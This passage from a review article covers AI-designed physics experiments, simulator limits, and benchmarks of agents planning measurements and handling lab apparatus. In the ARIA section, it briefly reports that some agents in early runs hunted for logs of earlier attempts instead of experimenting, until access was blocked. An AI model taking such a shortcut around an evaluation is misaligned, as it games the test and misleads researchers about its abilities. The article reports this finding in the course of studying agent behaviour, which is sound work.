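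Nobody has built any of these detectors, so the gain remains a prediction from a simulator. A full-scale test could be a long way off, since LIGO took more than 20 years from the start of construction to its first detection.

### Designs for a whole family of experiments

Each PyTheus design solves one problem, so a physicist who wants the same kind of state with more photons has to start the search again. Arlt and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) instead trained a language model to write short Python programs. Each program produces the right set-up for every member of a family of quantum states, including larger ones than the researchers had tried.

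*Meta-design* (Gragera Garcés, 2026) reports valid recipes for six of the 20 families the team tried. Four of the six already had known recipes, and the other two were new. The model is small, at roughly 100 million parameters, and cannot check whether its recipes are correct, so the team simulated the states that the set-ups would produce. No laboratory has built any of the set-ups yet.

A success rate of six in 20 is less of a problem here than it would be in most of science. The simulator calculates how close each state is to the target, so rejecting a wrong recipe takes only computing time. The model would be far less useful in a field where the only way to check a design was to build it.

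Checking gets harder with size, however. *ESQUERANTO* (Armezzani, Jaouni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Krenn's group on a new simulator, gives the number of coefficients needed to describe up to N photons spread over M paths as the number of ways to choose N items from M + N. That is 184,756 for ten photons in ten paths and about 30 million for ten photons in twenty paths.

### What the simulator leaves out

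Armezzani and colleagues argue that what a search can find depends as much on the physics in the simulator as on the search algorithm. A program that simulates only light will never propose a sensor in which atoms reshape a beam. The team compared ten optics simulators. All ten model lost photons, but only three include dephasing, a random jitter that blurs quantum interference, and only one handles the general case of a quantum system that exchanges energy with its surroundings. Their own simulator doesn't handle that case either. Their long-term aim is a single simulator that covers many kinds of physics.

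Missing physics can also make a bad design look good. Take a measurement of a small phase difference between two light paths. Physicists can prepare N photons so that either all of them take one path or all take the other, which gives an uncertainty of 1/N, compared with 1/√N for N ordinary photons. But dephasing hits such a state hard. In the model that Armezzani and colleagues use, if a one-photon difference between the two possibilities keeps a fraction ξ of its interference, an N-photon difference keeps only ξ^(N²). The uncertainty then becomes 1/(N ξ^(N²)). With ξ = 0.99, or 1% dephasing, the uncertainties in radians are:

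| Photons N | Ordinary light | N-photon state, no dephasing | N-photon state, 1% dephasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 14 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.51 |

If the simulator leaves out dephasing, the score always improves as photons are added. When dephasing is included, seven photons score best, and fourteen do worse than ordinary light. A laboratory that built the fourteen-photon design would find it about seven times less precise than predicted.

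Searching also exaggerates small simulator errors. Suppose a simulator misjudges each design by a random 2%, and a program compares a million equally good designs. The one with the best score will look nearly 10% better than it is, because it had the luckiest error. The bias is usually smaller, since designs from one simulator tend to share their errors, but it is always in the winner's favor.

Tolerances are a related problem. In a summary of the *Nature* review, Adrien warns that a design that looks excellent on paper is of little interest if nobody can make it or if it is too sensitive to real imperfections. Gravitational-wave detectors are an extreme case. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues found that changing a single component can alter the predicted properties by up to ten orders of magnitude. Even a much less sensitive design would need precise settings. Suppose an error of size w in any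 one setting doubles S, and the harm from smaller errors is proportional to their square. If all 169 settings are off by 3% of w, S gets about 15% worse, which is as much as the ring was supposed to gain. Experimenters can correct many such errors with feedback. A program can also allow for them by scoring each design many times with random faults added, but this multiplies the computing time.

The score also leaves out cost. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues limit the light power and arm length, but L does not penalize a design for needing another mirror or tunnel. They also assume that every component loses five parts per million of the light, their rough estimate of the lowest loss current technology allows, though mirrors from a real supplier would vary.

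How much this matters depends on the field. Superconducting qubits are among the easier cases. According to *When AI meets quantum information* (2026), fabricated devices agree fairly closely with their designs, and machine-learning models trained on simulated circuits can predict properties such as a qubit's frequency quickly enough to screen many layouts. General-purpose agents have also begun to do design work. Physicists at the University of Maryland report in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) that their agents turned a published idea for a microwave waveguide (a channel that carries microwaves) into a ready-to-manufacture design that fits the constraints of their own experiment. The agents also found a sequence of control pulses that, in simulation, performed more than ten times better than before.

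### Goals that do not fit in a score

Adhikari says he would most like to find "the wild new astrophysical thing no one has imagined". Nobody can write a score for that, because nobody knows what signal to look for. As a practical substitute, the averaged score rewards good sensitivity over a wide range of frequencies. But people choose that range by guessing where surprises might be, and a different range would lead to a different detector.

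Large experiments are also hard to design because they serve many purposes at once. *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* (2026) points out that the resolution, efficiency and cost of a particle detector or an observatory all depend on how the hardware and software work together, so designers should optimise them jointly. Dorigo (2026), a physicist at Italy's national institute for nuclear physics, argues that new AI techniques can cope with experiments that have several goals. They can probably handle the mathematics, but people still have to decide how much precision in one measurement to give up for another, and in a collaboration of thousands that decision is partly political.

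The tools also cannot go beyond the kinds of measurement they start with. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of Adam, a robot that chose its own experiments on yeast but could choose only growth experiments. Newer systems mostly recombine procedures from their documentation or training data. Researchers have done little work on the separate problem of inventing a measurement when the existing ones are inadequate. AI methods are more mature at deciding which reading to take next on an existing instrument.

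In *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents*, Arlt, Gu and Krenn (2025) tried to automate the choice of goal as well. Their system, AI-Mandel, is a group of language-model agents. One proposes an idea after reading abstracts of physics papers, others reject ideas that seem old or impractical, and another translates the remaining ideas into instructions for PyTheus. The system accepted 187 ideas, and PyTheus found a design for 184 of them. The researchers read all 184, picked the seven they found most interesting and developed two of those into papers. They believe many of the others could become papers or thesis projects. Nobody has yet built any of the designs.

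The search for a design succeeded 98% of the time, partly because the agents knew what PyTheus could do and proposed ideas to suit it. Physicists still had to decide which designs were worth their time, and this seems to be the bottleneck.

### GRACE and the wrong detector

Particle detectors ought to suit this method. *Designing particle physics experiments with artificial intelligence* (Figalli, Qasim and colleagues, 2026) describes detector design as a large optimisation task that rests on well-understood physics and reliable simulation. Results from an agent called GRACE suggest that a reliable simulator is not enough if the agent simulates the wrong detector.

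*GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) describes an agent built to propose improvements to a detector from a written request or a published paper. A language model extracts the dimensions and materials, writes a geometry file and runs Geant4, the standard program for simulating how particles pass through matter. The agent then changes the design and compares the results. It starts with quick approximations and moves to slower simulations when needed. The most detailed simulations take about 500 times as much computation.

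One test was to design a calorimeter, a dense detector that stops particles to measure their energy. GRACE compared three crystals, chose lead tungstate, and found that a set of towers pointing at the source gave 38.7% better energy resolution than one solid block. Hill and Ryoo note that CMS, one of the main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, uses the same material and geometry, but their prompt had already told the agent this. The improvement is also doubtful. The comparison used an average resolution of 2.26% for the solid block, but the three published values, 3.30%, 1.49% and 0.95%, average 1.91%. With the correct average, the gain falls to about 28%, and at the highest energy the solid block was better.

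For two other tests GRACE read papers about real experiments that use liquid argon, which gives off light when a particle passes through. DarkSide-50 looked for dark matter, and ProtoDUNE was a prototype for a large neutrino experiment. The instructions told GRACE to ignore the published performance and work out its own, to prevent it from copying the answers. Hill and Ryoo give the real figures elsewhere in their paper:

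| | GRACE's simulation | Real detector |
|---|---|---|
| DarkSide-50, light sensors | 75 photomultiplier tubes | 38 photomultiplier tubes |
| DarkSide-50, light detected per MeV | 1,479 photoelectrons | about 8,000 photoelectrons |
| ProtoDUNE, light sensors | 75 photomultiplier tubes | light guides and light traps |
| ProtoDUNE, light detected per MeV | 653 photoelectrons | 1.9 photoelectrons |

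The simulated DarkSide-50 had twice as many sensors as the real detector but detected less than a fifth as much light. The simulated ProtoDUNE detected over 300 times too much light, although its layout was so different from the real one that the ratio doesn't cleanly measure simulator error. A physicist would normally check a simulation against the existing detector before using it to plan the next one, but the rule against looking at published performance prevented that check.

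In both cases, GRACE proposed increasing the number of sensors from 75 to 100. For ProtoDUNE, it predicted 33% more light by simple scaling, without simulating the new layout. For DarkSide-50, it reported that the same change tripled the light at one energy. The tripling looks like a mistake, because a third more sensors should catch roughly a third more light. Hill and Ryoo suggest a possible physical cause but advise caution. They also say that GRACE noted several odd results, such as position readings that got worse as the signal got stronger, without running further simulations to explain them.

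Both collaborations later chose to collect more light, which Hill and Ryoo see as some support for GRACE, though they accept that the principle is well understood and not new. DarkSide-50's successor replaced photomultiplier tubes with silicon sensors partly because silicon is less radioactive, a kind of reason GRACE could not take into account. GRACE also ignores cost, schedule and engineering feasibility. In the calorimeter test, it left out radiation damage and the way the crystals' light output changes with temperature, both of which matter for lead tungstate.

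The agent ran on a mid-range Claude model, and Hill and Ryoo found in early trials that a stronger one made fewer geometry mistakes. Current models would probably do better still, and errors such as a miscalculated average should be easy to eliminate. But someone will still have to give the model information such as the price of silicon sensors or the radioactivity of a particular batch of glass.

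### Designs that physicists cannot explain

According to the summary of Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* ("AI designs experiments that no human understands any more"), nobody understands why the new gravitational-wave detector works. Wengenmayr explains in *Artificial Inspiration*, an article in the Max Planck Society's magazine, that this bothers people because physics aims to understand nature, and a black box undermines that aim even if its answers are right.

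In Quanta Magazine's less dramatic account of the same detector, the design baffled Adhikari's team, but after months of work they found an explanation that they think is probably correct. Similarly, physicists at first suspected an error in both MELVIN's unexpected result and the entanglement-swapping design, but later found explanations for them.

"Black box" is also a misleading description of computer-designed interferometers. Every mirror has a known position and reflectivity, and physicists can use the simulator to calculate the light at any point, whereas nobody can say what most of the numbers inside a trained neural network stand for. Physicists still lack a short explanation of why the whole arrangement performs so well. They can look for one by experimenting on the simulation, for example by removing a mirror to see at which frequencies it performs worse.

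Researchers do not always manage to understand the designs that AI produces. In the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026), Krenn says that understanding a design often took his group days or weeks, "if we understood them at all". The famous examples are therefore a biased sample, since a design that nobody could explain is less likely to be published. The language model that writes recipes in Python is partly a response to this problem, because a researcher can read the code and see which structures repeat as the experiment grows. So far, this helps only with the minority of problems for which the model finds a valid recipe.

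An explanation matters more when the design is expensive to test without one. A laboratory can build a tabletop quantum-optics experiment and see whether it works. But if a detector costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a good score may come from a flaw in the simulator that nobody would find until after construction. An explanation based on established theory gives an independent reason to believe the prediction, and it makes cheaper tests possible. Adhikari's team now has a likely principle behind the ring, so physicists could test that principle in a small interferometer before anyone builds three kilometres of vacuum pipe.

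## Choosing what to measure next

Once an apparatus works, the experimenter has to decide after every reading whether to repeat it, change a setting, measure more precisely or look somewhere else. Statisticians can estimate the value of the next reading, provided somebody has already listed what is uncertain. AI systems have more trouble making that list and revising it when a reading doesn't fit.

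### What a reading is worth

Let θ be the quantity an experimenter wants to know, such as a voltage, and let d be a design, meaning a choice of what to measure, when and how precisely. The expected information gain of the design is

EIG(d) = H[p(θ)] − E_y H[p(θ | y, d)].

Here p(θ) is the experimenter's current belief, a probability for each possible value of θ, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a belief is. The reading that design d would produce is y, and p(θ | y, d) is the belief the experimenter would hold after seeing it. Nobody knows y in advance, so E_y averages over all possible readings, weighted by their probability under the current belief. The formula gives the experimenter's current uncertainty minus the uncertainty they expect to have after the measurement. *MAD Physics* (Jain, Bennani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1956 paper by the statistician D. V. Lindley as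 an early source for this approach.

If the belief is a bell curve with variance v, the gain is ½ log₂(v before / v after) bits. Each bit gained halves the width of the curve.

Suppose the experimenter has a budget of ten units and knows the voltage to within about 10, which gives a starting variance of 100. A cheap reading costs one unit and has a scatter of 1, while a precise reading costs ten units and has a scatter of 0.2.

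- Ten cheap readings leave a variance of 1²/10 = 0.1, a gain of 4.98 bits.
- One precise reading leaves a variance of 0.2² = 0.04, a gain of 5.64 bits.

The precise reading is the better choice, but an experimenter who always picks the reading with the highest gain per unit of budget would miss it. The first rough reading gains 3.3 bits for one unit, while the precise one gains 5.6 bits for ten. The experimenter would take the rough reading and then have too little left for the precise one. To avoid this, a planner has to compare ways of using the whole budget, which takes much more computing than comparing single readings.

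The answer can also change if the voltage itself varies. Suppose it fluctuates from one reading to the next with standard deviation τ, and the experimenter wants its average. The variance left is (1 + τ²)/10 after ten less precise readings and 0.04 + τ² after one precise reading.

| Variation τ | Ten cheap readings | One precise reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.04 |

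The cheap readings are better once τ exceeds about 0.26. If τ is 0.5, an experimenter who takes the precise reading would report an uncertainty of 0.2 when the real one is 0.54, and a single reading can't reveal the mistake. Ten cheap readings wouldn't reliably reveal it either, because their scatter would be 1.12 instead of 1. Two precise readings on different days probably would, but they would take twice the budget.

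The formula can handle this if θ includes τ as a second unknown. If θ is only the voltage, the precise reading ranks highest, and nothing in the result signals a problem. Someone has to suspect that the voltage varies before the calculation can include that variation.

### Searching for the best setting

Many laboratory decisions have the simpler aim of finding the settings that give the best result. For example, a physicist feeding a laser beam into an optical fibre turns the screws on two mirrors until as much light as possible comes out of the far end.

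Bayesian optimisation automates this kind of search. A program fits a statistical model to the readings so far, and the model gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for every untried setting. The program combines these into a score, commonly μ + 2σ, tries the setting with the highest score, adds the result to its data and fits the model again. If the model predicts 10 ± 0.5 for setting A and 8 ± 2 for setting B, their scores are 11 and 12, so the program tries B, because its greater uncertainty means it could still beat A despite the lower prediction.

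This works well when there are only a few settings to adjust and an instrument can measure the score. If the settings are four screws and the score is a power meter reading, for example, anything more elaborate is hard to justify.

If the laser's power drops as the room warms up, the program will attribute the loss to whichever screw it turned last. Most of the statistical models also assume that nearby settings give similar results, so a search can miss a resonance that is narrower than the gap between its trials. The goal may change too. A physicist who sees an unexpected second spot in the beam may decide that it is more interesting than the power, but the score doesn't account for it. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, a report for the British research funder ARIA, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) suggest that agents could be useful when instruments change, people renegotiate the constraints or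 the objective evolves.

Language models have not replaced statistical methods for the narrow kind of search. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang et al., 2026) compared five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with published optimisers on seven data sets from chemistry, biology and materials science. Each data set was a table of known results, so running an experiment meant looking up an entry. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best optimiser scores 1, no set-up using a language model averaged 1, though the models beat the best optimiser on two data sets. Their knowledge of chemistry helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, but the confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to two and a half batches.

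The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning but mostly chose candidates close to ones they had already tried. Explicitly asking them to explore made no difference. Akke and colleagues also removed the past results from an agent's prompt and let it learn from them only through a statistical tool. The agent then explored about as much as a standard optimiser, with no clear effect on its scores. It might be sensible for the language model to decide what to vary and for the optimiser to pick the next point.

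ARIA set agents a harder search, with 40 ingredients to mix into an alloy, noisy readings of four properties and a penalty for every experiment after the fifteenth. It scored the alloys on their true properties, so a lucky reading did not help. Rowstron and Chadha let some agents write their own code and others carry lessons from one run to the next, and found that, surprisingly, neither automatically helped much. Gemini 3.1 with code made the best alloys on average but used about 159 experiments, against 35 for GPT-5.4. Several agents wrote optimisers so large that they ran out of time or memory.

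### A budget for measuring unfamiliar physics

Finding out how something works is a different task from finding its best setting. MAD Physics, which Google DeepMind released in May 2026, tests the first task in three simulated environments: balls that attract one another and collide in a box, a swirling two-dimensional fluid, and two quantum particles in a box. Jain and colleagues altered the laws so agents could not rely on memory. In some versions gravity weakens as 1/r instead of 1/r², an extra sideways force acts on the fluid, or a different rule turns the quantum wavefunction into probabilities.

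The agent chooses what to measure, when and how precisely. A reading uses 2, 5 or 10 units of its budget and has a scatter of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, respectively. The budget is 200 units for the balls and the fluid. For the quantum particles, which every measurement disturbs, the agent gets five fresh starts with 30 units each. After using up its budget, it has to predict the system's state at a later time.

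At these rates, precision is worth far more than in the voltage example. An agent can spend ten units on five noisier readings, whose average has a scatter of 0.045, or on one reading with a scatter of 0.001. But 200 units cover only 20 of the precise readings, and the balls keep moving between them.

The team tested four Gemini models. Here are their prediction errors with basic instructions, where "altered" means two changes to the physics at once:

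| Model | Balls, normal | Balls, altered | Fluid, normal | Fluid, altered | Quantum, normal | Quantum, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 6.61 | 1,241 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.97 | 199 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.93 | 38.7 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

Each environment has its own error scale. For the balls, an error of 1 equals the diagonal of the box, so the huge values come from predictions far outside it. Even 0.29 is poor, because a program that always answered "the centre of the box" would do at least as well if the balls were equally likely to be anywhere. No model beat 0.29 in any version of that environment, including the one with normal gravity.

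Not all of this can be blamed on the choice of readings. Several balls attracting and colliding usually form a chaotic system, in which tiny errors grow quickly, so even well-chosen readings might not support a long forecast. The score also combines performance at choosing readings, working out the law and calculating the prediction.

In a side test, Jain and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro the form of an altered physical law and asked it to measure one unknown number, the strength of the alteration. Its estimates were accurate when the strength was zero and consistently too low otherwise, so they leaned towards ordinary physics.

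In some runs, longer instructions told the agent to estimate the information gain of two or three possible readings and choose the one with the highest gain per unit of cost. That rule picks the wrong plan in the voltage example, but following a procedure still helped on many tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error on the altered balls fell from 38.7 to 0.49, while Gemini 3 Flash's error on the altered quantum system rose from 0.39 to 0.92. Each figure comes from only three random starts, so single comparisons mean little. The tests date from late 2025, and Google has released much stronger models since.

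### Choosing experiments in invented worlds

Newer models choose better than chance. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as hidden particles or forces that change over time. The agent releases test particles, picks when to observe them, and submits a program that predicts their motion and a written explanation. To pass, it needs an accurate program and an explanation that a separate language model rates highly against an expert's marking scheme. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% when counting the best of five. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%, respectively.

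Wiemann and colleagues also ran a version in which a program placed the particles at random and the agent only interpreted the results. Both leading models did better when they placed the particles themselves. Open-weight models did about equally well either way, which suggests that their choices of experiment added little.

Of the two leading models, Opus 4.7 kept improving up to the maximum of 16 rounds of experiments, while GPT-5.5's pass rate stopped improving after about four. GPT-5.5's predictions still kept getting more accurate, and Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it settles on a law early and then only adjusts the numbers in it. Agents in EmbodiedLab, a laboratory benchmark, settle even earlier and stop after one design.

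The main cause of failure was too little experimenting. In one case, a force changed over time, but the agent didn't measure at enough different times to find out. This resembles the voltage problem, except that here nothing prevented the agent from taking those measurements. Opus 4.7 coped well with noise in one world, even when the noise reached half the size of the signal, because the model recognised it and designed experiments to reduce its effect.

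ARIA's benchmark uses an agent called Albert, whose language-model components explore, propose hypotheses, choose which one to test, carry out the experiment and summarize the notes. Albert gets up to 24 hours in each of five virtual worlds (chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference), each with about five hidden rules. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in the physics world.

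The scoring is generous because it takes the best of three runs and does not penalize rules that Albert made up. Older models did much worse. The June web version of ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) predates the current generation of models.

Albert's instruments are also simulated, and in several of the worlds they return nearly the same answer every time. ARIA warns that these are not real laboratories. The results show that agents can plan experiments to find hidden rules, but provide little evidence about whether they can judge if a reading is sound. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, so ARIA had to block access to the logs.

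### Ignoring the evidence

A well-chosen experiment is wasted if its result does not change anything. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific areas, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, each with two kinds of agent software.

To see how the agents reasoned, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and then mark which step depended on which. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* puts the sample at 619 runs. Human experts agreed with the labels about 96% of the time in a check on 25 of them. The main findings were:

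| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent collected a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Several independent tests supported one hypothesis | 7% |

Some of these numbers sound worse than they are. A run counts toward the 68% if it ignored even one result, and the rate was highest, at 82%, in routine tasks such as setting up a simulation, where ignoring a result may do no harm. In tasks that required testing hypotheses, it was 60%. The 26% is a share of all runs, some of which may never have encountered contrary evidence. The last row is harder to excuse, because even in areas where the whole task was to work out something hidden, no more than a tenth of runs backed a hypothesis with several independent tests.

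Better agent software made little difference. In the team's statistical model, agent software accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the AI model's reasoning ability. The team also gave some agents the opening steps of a successful run. One or two steps were enough to help on routine tasks, but on tasks such as identifying an unknown molecule, agents improved only when they got nearly the whole solution.

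Most of the tasks are in chemistry and materials science, so the percentages don't transfer directly to physics, but two areas are close to it. In one, the agent measured the resistance between points of a hidden circuit and had to work out how the resistors were connected, which requires almost no chemistry. In the other, it operated a real atomic force microscope, which feels a surface with a fine tip, and in the hardest version had to find a mathematical law from its own scans. Agents reasoned in much the same way whether they were following a procedure or investigating an unknown. That failure to adapt probably carries over to physics, where researchers have to switch between the two.

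The choice of models is a bigger reason for caution, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Science News noted that agents built on dedicated reasoning models still needed testing.

### What newer models do

In October, Zhang and Li (2026) introduced a direct test of whether an agent works from its data in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* They took 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data and edited the data files, removing the evidence for the right answer in one version and altering it to support a different answer in another. An agent that works from its data should change its answer or object in the first case and follow the evidence in the second.

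Claude Opus 5.5 answered 98% of the original questions correctly, and 85% when given no data. When the evidence was reversed, it followed the new evidence in 59% of runs. It met all three conditions (answering correctly, reacting to missing evidence and reacting to reversed evidence) only 35% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 33% of the time. In one run, an agent reported that the key gene was missing from the data, then gave that gene as the answer anyway because it was the only option left.

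The multiple-choice format partly explains why agents keep an old answer after the evidence for it is gone. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", Claude agents did this less than half as often. A human biologist might also distrust data that contradict a well-known fact, but in most of the runs where agents kept the old answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

When meaningless codes replaced the gene names in the ten questions about genes, the share of Claude runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could analyse the data, but knowing the expected answer seems to have got in the way.

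This may also explain why Akke and colleagues found the opposite fault when they tracked how their models' beliefs changed during a search. A rational experimenter cannot predict the direction of their next change in belief, because if they expected to raise an estimate, they would already have raised it. The models' changes were predictable, in a way that showed they were overreacting to each new batch of data. These models had no memorized best candidate to stick to, whereas Zhang and Li's agents usually did.

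Making agents write down their beliefs may help with both faults. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that only planned its work never explicitly revised a belief against its evidence. When a protocol required it to record each hypothesis, test and belief, it made revisions that a reader could trace to a particular result, though a traceable revision can still be wrong.

The equivalent in physics of coding the gene names would be to hide from the agent which quantity it is measuring. An agent that gets 9.66 m/s² from a pendulum and knows the textbook value of g could adjust its analysis to bring the result closer to that value. The same could happen with a quantity that nobody has measured, because there is usually a theoretical prediction, and the agent has probably read it.

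## Handling apparatus and reading instruments

Taking a measurement at an ordinary bench involves tasks such as hanging weights on a hook, seating a lens squarely in its holder, and waiting for a dial to settle before reading it. AI agents currently fail at this handling much more often than at the physics. They can skip it when software runs the whole experiment, as it does for a cold qubit chip.

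The clearest evidence comes from *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulated teaching laboratory released in October. The laboratory has 35 experiments: 12 in mechanics, 7 in electricity, 6 in optics, 3 in thermal physics and 7 in chemistry. An agent gets a goal and a bench but no procedure, and must operate a robot arm and read the instruments through cameras.

### What the arm and cameras have to do

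One of the experiments is to measure g with pendulums, to within 0.3%. A student grabs the bob without thinking about it, but a robot first has to work out where the bob is. A camera image fixes an object's direction but not its distance. If the lens has a focal length of f pixels, an object that appears u pixels to the right of the image's centre, at a distance Z from the camera, is really

X = Zu/f

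to the right. Suppose f = 600, u = 150 and the bob is 80 cm away. An agent that puts it at 84 cm will send the gripper 1 cm too far to the right and 4 cm too deep, so the fingers close on air or knock the bob.

The simulated arm is a Franka Panda, a common research robot with seven joints and a two-finger gripper. Two fixed cameras point at the bench and a third is mounted on the wrist. In the standard condition, the agent gets the images, the cameras' calibration, the arm's position and a solver that converts a hand position into joint angles. It has to write its own code for everything else, including finding objects and avoiding collisions.

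The simulator draws new hidden values for every run, so an agent can't look up the answer. For the 30 experiments that require a measurement, tolerances range from 0.2% to 5%, and even the best fixed guess would be close enough only 4% of the time. The agent must also base its answer on readings that match the simulator's log, return the bench to its original state, and submit only once.

The cantilever experiment is a good example of how much a bench task involves. A metal strip sticks out of a clamp, and the agent has to find the strip's stiffness, EI, and the clamp's stiffness, k, each to within 0.5%. If a force F presses down at a distance L from the clamp, the strip sinks at that point by

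y = FL³/(3EI) + FL²/k.

The first term is the strip bending, and the second is the clamp giving way slightly. With a 250-gram load at 40 cm, EI = 5 N m² and k = 200 N m per radian, the strip bends by 10.5 mm and the clamp adds 2.0 mm. An agent that ignored the clamp would get a stiffness 16% too low, over 30 times the permitted error. The clamp accounts for 16% of the movement at 40 cm and 27% at 20 cm, so readings at different distances can separate the two effects.

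The height gauge may also be off by up to half a millimetre, its rail may tilt, and the unloaded strip may bow slightly. All three errors cancel if the agent reads the gauge at each position without a load and subtracts that from the loaded reading. To do that, the arm has to lift small weights from a rack, balance them on the strip, push the gauge along until it clicks into a hole, back away, and read a display to three decimal places. It then repeats the sequence with another load and returns every weight to the rack.

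### How often agents succeed

Gao and colleagues tested seven models. An experiment is "basic" here if a standard procedure is accurate enough, and "advanced" if the agent has to choose conditions, adapt to its readings, identify a model or act on the result. The last column covers five tasks in which the agent tries to get the best possible result, such as building the strongest bridge or getting the most laser light into a fibre.

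| Agent | All 35 | Basic (18) | Advanced (12) | Best result (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% | 38.9% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.7% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.7% | 36.1% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 8.6% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.9% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

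The percentages are consistent with two runs per task. If so, Opus 5.5 passed 29 of 70 runs and Astra passed 25, a gap too small to rank them. The three strongest models ran at medium reasoning effort, and the comparison doesn't include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

A pass rate also understates how often agents measured correctly. Of the runs that submitted a number, 61.6% were within tolerance, but many of those failed for other reasons, such as missing evidence or an untidy bench. For the three strongest models, between 21% and 45% of the runs that met every earlier requirement failed the last one, which in most tasks is putting everything back. That failure is fairly minor, though it matters more if the next experiment needs the same bench.

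When Gao and colleagues rescored the 30 measurement tasks with tolerances ten times wider, the average pass rate rose only from 19.3% to 20.7%. So agents mostly either complete the measurement properly or fail in ways no reasonable tolerance would cover.

For each failed run, the team looked for the first uncorrected mistake that made success impossible. For each agent, 62% to 80% of failures began with a handling mistake. The weaker agents mostly dropped objects, tipped them over or missed the key they were trying to press. The stronger ones gripped better but bumped the arm into the apparatus or set parts down in the wrong place. Misread instruments accounted for 8% to 23% of failures, and mistakes in experimental reasoning for at most 25%.

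### Taking the task apart

The most informative test removed one part of the job at a time, keeping the goals and scoring the same. The first four conditions use five experiments, one from each discipline: the stiffness of a spring (Hooke's law), the specific heat of a solid, the focal length of a lens, an unknown resistor and an acid titration. The last uses 27 of the 30 measurement tasks. These are GPT-6 Astra's results:

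| What the agent receives | What it still has to do | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Everything | 5 | 20% |
| The method and formulas | Handle the apparatus, read the instruments | 5 | 20% |
| Every operation carried out for it | Choose the method, read the instruments | 5 | 90% |
| The method and the operations | Read the instruments | 5 | 80% |
| The readings, as text | Calculate the answer | 27 | 96% |

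Unaided, Astra passed the spring experiment every time and the other four never.

In the second condition it got a laboratory handout with the principle, the conditions for each measurement and the formulas. Its result on each task was unchanged. DeepSeek and Kimi stayed at zero.

In the third condition, the agent had no handout but could call three tools to move a part to a named place, press a control or slide a rider along its rail. The tools always worked but never returned a reading, so the agent still had to plan the experiment and use the cameras. Astra now passed 90% of its runs. Its one remaining weakness was specific heat, where it passed half. Runs in that experiment failed because agents did not correct for heat lost to the room. DeepSeek went from 0% to 80% and Kimi from 0% to 70%.

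All three agents did worse with the handout and the tools than with the tools alone. Kimi's score fell from 70% to 40%. Astra and DeepSeek dropped less, probably by a single run each, which could be chance.

In the last condition, the agents had no bench and only had to work out the result from instrument readings that a scripted reference solution had taken. Astra passed 96% of the tasks, and so did GLM-5.3-Flash, which had failed every task on the bench.

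The jump from 20% to 90% is a difference of about seven runs out of ten, which is hard to attribute to luck even in a sample this small. These agents know how to find a spring constant or a focal length and can usually plan the experiment, but they cannot reliably set up the apparatus so that its readings are meaningful. The 96% is a weaker result than it looks because the reference solution already specified what to measure. The 90% is an upper limit, since no real robot places a part perfectly every time.

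All 35 experiments are also standard textbook exercises or extensions of them, so the models' training data must include many accounts of how to do them. Knowing the method would be stronger evidence of experimental skill if nobody had described the apparatus before.

Better vision did little to help the agents. When Gao and colleagues gave them exact depth measurements and collision-free motion planning, success rates rose by at most 10 points. The agents still had to grasp and place objects themselves, and runs kept failing at those steps.

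### A spring that had not stopped moving

Kimi K3 passed both its spring runs when it planned the experiment itself, but only one of two when it also had the handout. It almost certainly failed the other because it read the pointer before the tray had come to rest. That error occurred in one of the runs with both the handout and the tools. Only the spring experiment uses a tray, and no other agent failed it in those runs.

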